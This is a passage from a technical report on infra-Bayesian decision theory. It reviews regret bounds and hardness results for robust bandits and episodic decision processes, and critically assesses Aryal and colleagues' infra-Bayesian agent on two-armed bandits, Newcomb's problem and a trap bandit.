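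These bounds require each law to consist of equations about average outcomes, such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to this constant". Laws made of inequalities can be far harder to learn. Kosoy constructed a family of problems, with arms on a sphere in D dimensions, whose laws approach simple inequalities. In the limit, any learner's regret grows at least as fast as T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). With D = 21 this is T^0.9, and halving the lower bound on average regret takes 1,024 times as many rounds. The interval from 0.3 to 0.45 in this report's first example is also an inequality. An agent can still learn such laws if it has only a few arms, by the argument about averages above. The difficulty arises when it must generalise from the arms it has tried to many others.

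*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) moves from bandits to problems with several steps. An "action" can be a complete policy for an episode, and the observation is everything that happens during that episode. A hypothesis assigns each policy a credal set. The framework can therefore express a repeated Newcomb-like problem by assigning to each policy the outcomes that follow if the predictor foresees it.

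Appel and Kosoy's central quantity measures how much regret an agent may have to accept from hypotheses that it cannot yet distinguish from its current predictions. This regret should shrink as the predictions become more accurate. They proved that if it shrinks more slowly than every power of the prediction error, no learner can achieve regret of order T^*q* for any *q* below 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power, and the agent can predict well enough, some learner can achieve regret of that order for some *q* below 1.

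To make the predictions, they designed an algorithm that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and it makes money if it is true and the market's forecasts lie outside what it allows. A further, pessimistic bettor makes money if the market expects better results than the agent gets. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win forever, so a true hypothesis can't keep finding errors in the forecasts. With a million hypotheses, the total squared error relative to a true one stays below about 19 with 99 per cent probability, however many rounds there are. (The error is measured by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1.)

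Appel and Kosoy then derived bounds for two special cases. For a version of Kosoy's bandits with finitely many arms and outcomes, they reduced the dependence on the dimension from D² to D. The other case is an episodic decision process with H steps, S visible states and A actions, in which Murphy chooses each transition from a credal set. Over T episodes, the regret is of order

H × √(S³AT),

again ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

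Regret here is measured against the best worst-case guarantee, as it is throughout infra-Bayesianism. Tian and colleagues had shown that if regret is instead measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, it can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The weaker worst-case standard makes learning feasible, but it doesn't require the agent to exploit an opponent's mistakes unless one of the agent's laws describes them.

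The bound for decision processes doesn't cover counterfactual mugging or transparent boxes as the previous sections modelled them. It assumes that the agent sees the state, but the supra-POMDPs hide Omega's prediction. It also uses credal sets without vanishing mass. The algorithm is not computationally efficient either. Appel and Kosoy left open whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in this setting in time polynomial in H, S, A and T. A polynomial-time algorithm was already known for agents that observe their opponent's actions, but an agent usually can't observe which distribution Murphy chose.

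*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gave the first polynomial-time learner for a class of this kind. The arms and outcomes both lie in Euclidean balls, and each law is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. The learner maintains an ellipsoid that contains the combinations of arm and outcome it considers possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case inside it. When the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it, which happens only about log T times in T rounds.

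In a simple version, the learner plays each arm for a block of *n* rounds. Averages over *n* rounds have an error of about 1/√*n*, so the total regret is roughly *n* + T/√*n*. The best choice of *n* makes this about T^(2/3). An improved version also scores outcomes outside the ellipsoid, and ends a block as soon as the evidence against the learner's current beliefs is strong enough. This reduces the regret to order √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the T^(2/3) result themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from their notes.

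Slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, if the arms can form an arbitrary polytope, or if the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters can all multiply one another in the equations. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true law. Kosoy and Pathak also found a class in which finding the best arm for a known law is easy but learning the law is hard.

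These results do not show that Newcomb's problem, which has a finite list of outcomes, is hard to learn. An agent that can list all its policies can run Exp3 on them in polynomial time. The hard cases have too many arms to list, and they are also where an agent most needs to exploit structure. Kosoy and Pathak leave efficient learners for Appel and Kosoy's more general setting as an open problem.

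### The first working agent

In 2026, Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, a proof of concept for problems without states. Its beliefs are a set of measures with offsets, the objects used in the update rule for counterfactual mugging. The set is infinite, but the program stores only its corners, because no other points can affect the worst case. Updating never creates new corners, so the stored set stays small.

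The agent considers a finite list of policies, including randomised ones. In each round it calculates the worst-case value of every policy, chooses the best, samples an action from it and updates its beliefs. For a bandit, it summarises its history by counting how often it has pulled each arm and how often each arm has given a reward.

As a first check, Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single measure, which removes all Knightian uncertainty, and compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandit problems. Both agents used the same list of possible success rates and the same random seeds, and their regret and choices matched exactly.

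A second experiment used two arms whose chances of failure could change in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.2 and 0.6 for arm 2. If a failure has a loss of 1, the worst-case expected losses are 0.7 and 0.6, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2. At worst, this loses 0.3 more per round than pulling arm 1 would (0.6 against 0.3), whereas always pulling arm 1 could lose 0.5 more per round than pulling arm 2 (0.7 against 0.2).

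Each classical agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these combinations favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the intervals would also have chosen arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent learned nothing here and would have stayed with arm 2 even if arm 1 had done better for thousands of rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary might be making arm 1 look attractive. But the agent would behave this way because it was given only one law. If its prior had also included laws with fixed probabilities, it could have learned from arm 1's success.

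#### Newcomb's problem without learning

The agent's test on Newcomb's problem used small payoffs:

| | Omega predicts one-boxing | Omega predicts two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $10 | $0 |
| Two-box | $11 | $1 |

Let *p* be the probability with which the agent one-boxes, and let α be Omega's accuracy, from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for a perfect predictor. Omega knows *p* and predicts one-boxing with probability

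*q* = *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The opaque box contributes $10 whenever Omega predicts one-boxing, and two-boxing always adds $1. The expected payoff is therefore

10*q* + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10α + *p*(20α − 11).

This rises with *p* when 20α is greater than 11, so always one-boxing is best when the accuracy is above 55 per cent and always two-boxing is best when it is below. At exactly 55 per cent, every policy earns $5.50 on average. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns $10 and two-boxing earns $1.

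The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy that Aryal and colleagues simulated, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes. They report that the same method finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, where some versions require a random choice.

However, the program already contained all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned", and the agent did not update its beliefs. Any program that used the formula above to compare policies would have made the same choices. The experiment confirms that the code calculates the value of a policy correctly when the model takes the policy as input, but it does not test whether an agent that starts without this model would learn to one-box.

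#### The trap bandit

The agent did learn something in the last experiment. One of two arms succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each success earns 1 point. A "safe" world has no catastrophes. In a "risky" world, the arm that succeeds more often also has a small chance of a catastrophe that loses 1,000 points. The reported figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull, which would make each pull of that arm 9.6 points worse on average than a pull of the other.

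The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior about which arm was which, but was uncertain in the Knightian sense about whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky. Some were "greedy", meaning they always chose the arm with the highest expected value, and others used Thompson sampling.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Agent's prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
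|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

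A median regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm. Once the infra-Bayesian agent had learned which arm succeeded more often, it avoided that arm, because the worst case included a trap. The greedy Bayesian with a badly wrong prior had a median regret of 609.6, or more than sixty pulls of the trapped arm. It assumed the world was safe, and every pull without a catastrophe seemed to confirm this.

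In mostly safe worlds, the same caution gave the infra-Bayesian agent a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent pulled the poorer arm in about 99 rounds out of 100 to avoid a trap that was usually absent.

The comparison in risky worlds depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. If *r* is the probability that the world is risky, the better-looking arm has an expected value of 0.7 − 10*r* points, and the other arm has 0.3. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is which therefore avoids the better-looking one whenever *r* is above 4 per cent. One that started with even odds of a risky world would also have been cautious. In the experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent beat a Bayesian that put the risk at 1 per cent when it was 99 per cent, but did no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior.

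Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, so total regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. In a safe world, the cautious agent loses 0.4 points every round, however long it plays. This is consistent with the learnability theorems, which measure regret against the best worst-case guarantee under a law, whereas Aryal and colleagues measure it against the best policy for the actual world. But the program does not demonstrate the vanishing regret that the convergence claim requires. It handles only small sets of hypotheses and only problems without states. They also did not run it on counterfactual mugging or transparent boxes, where the agent sees something before it acts.
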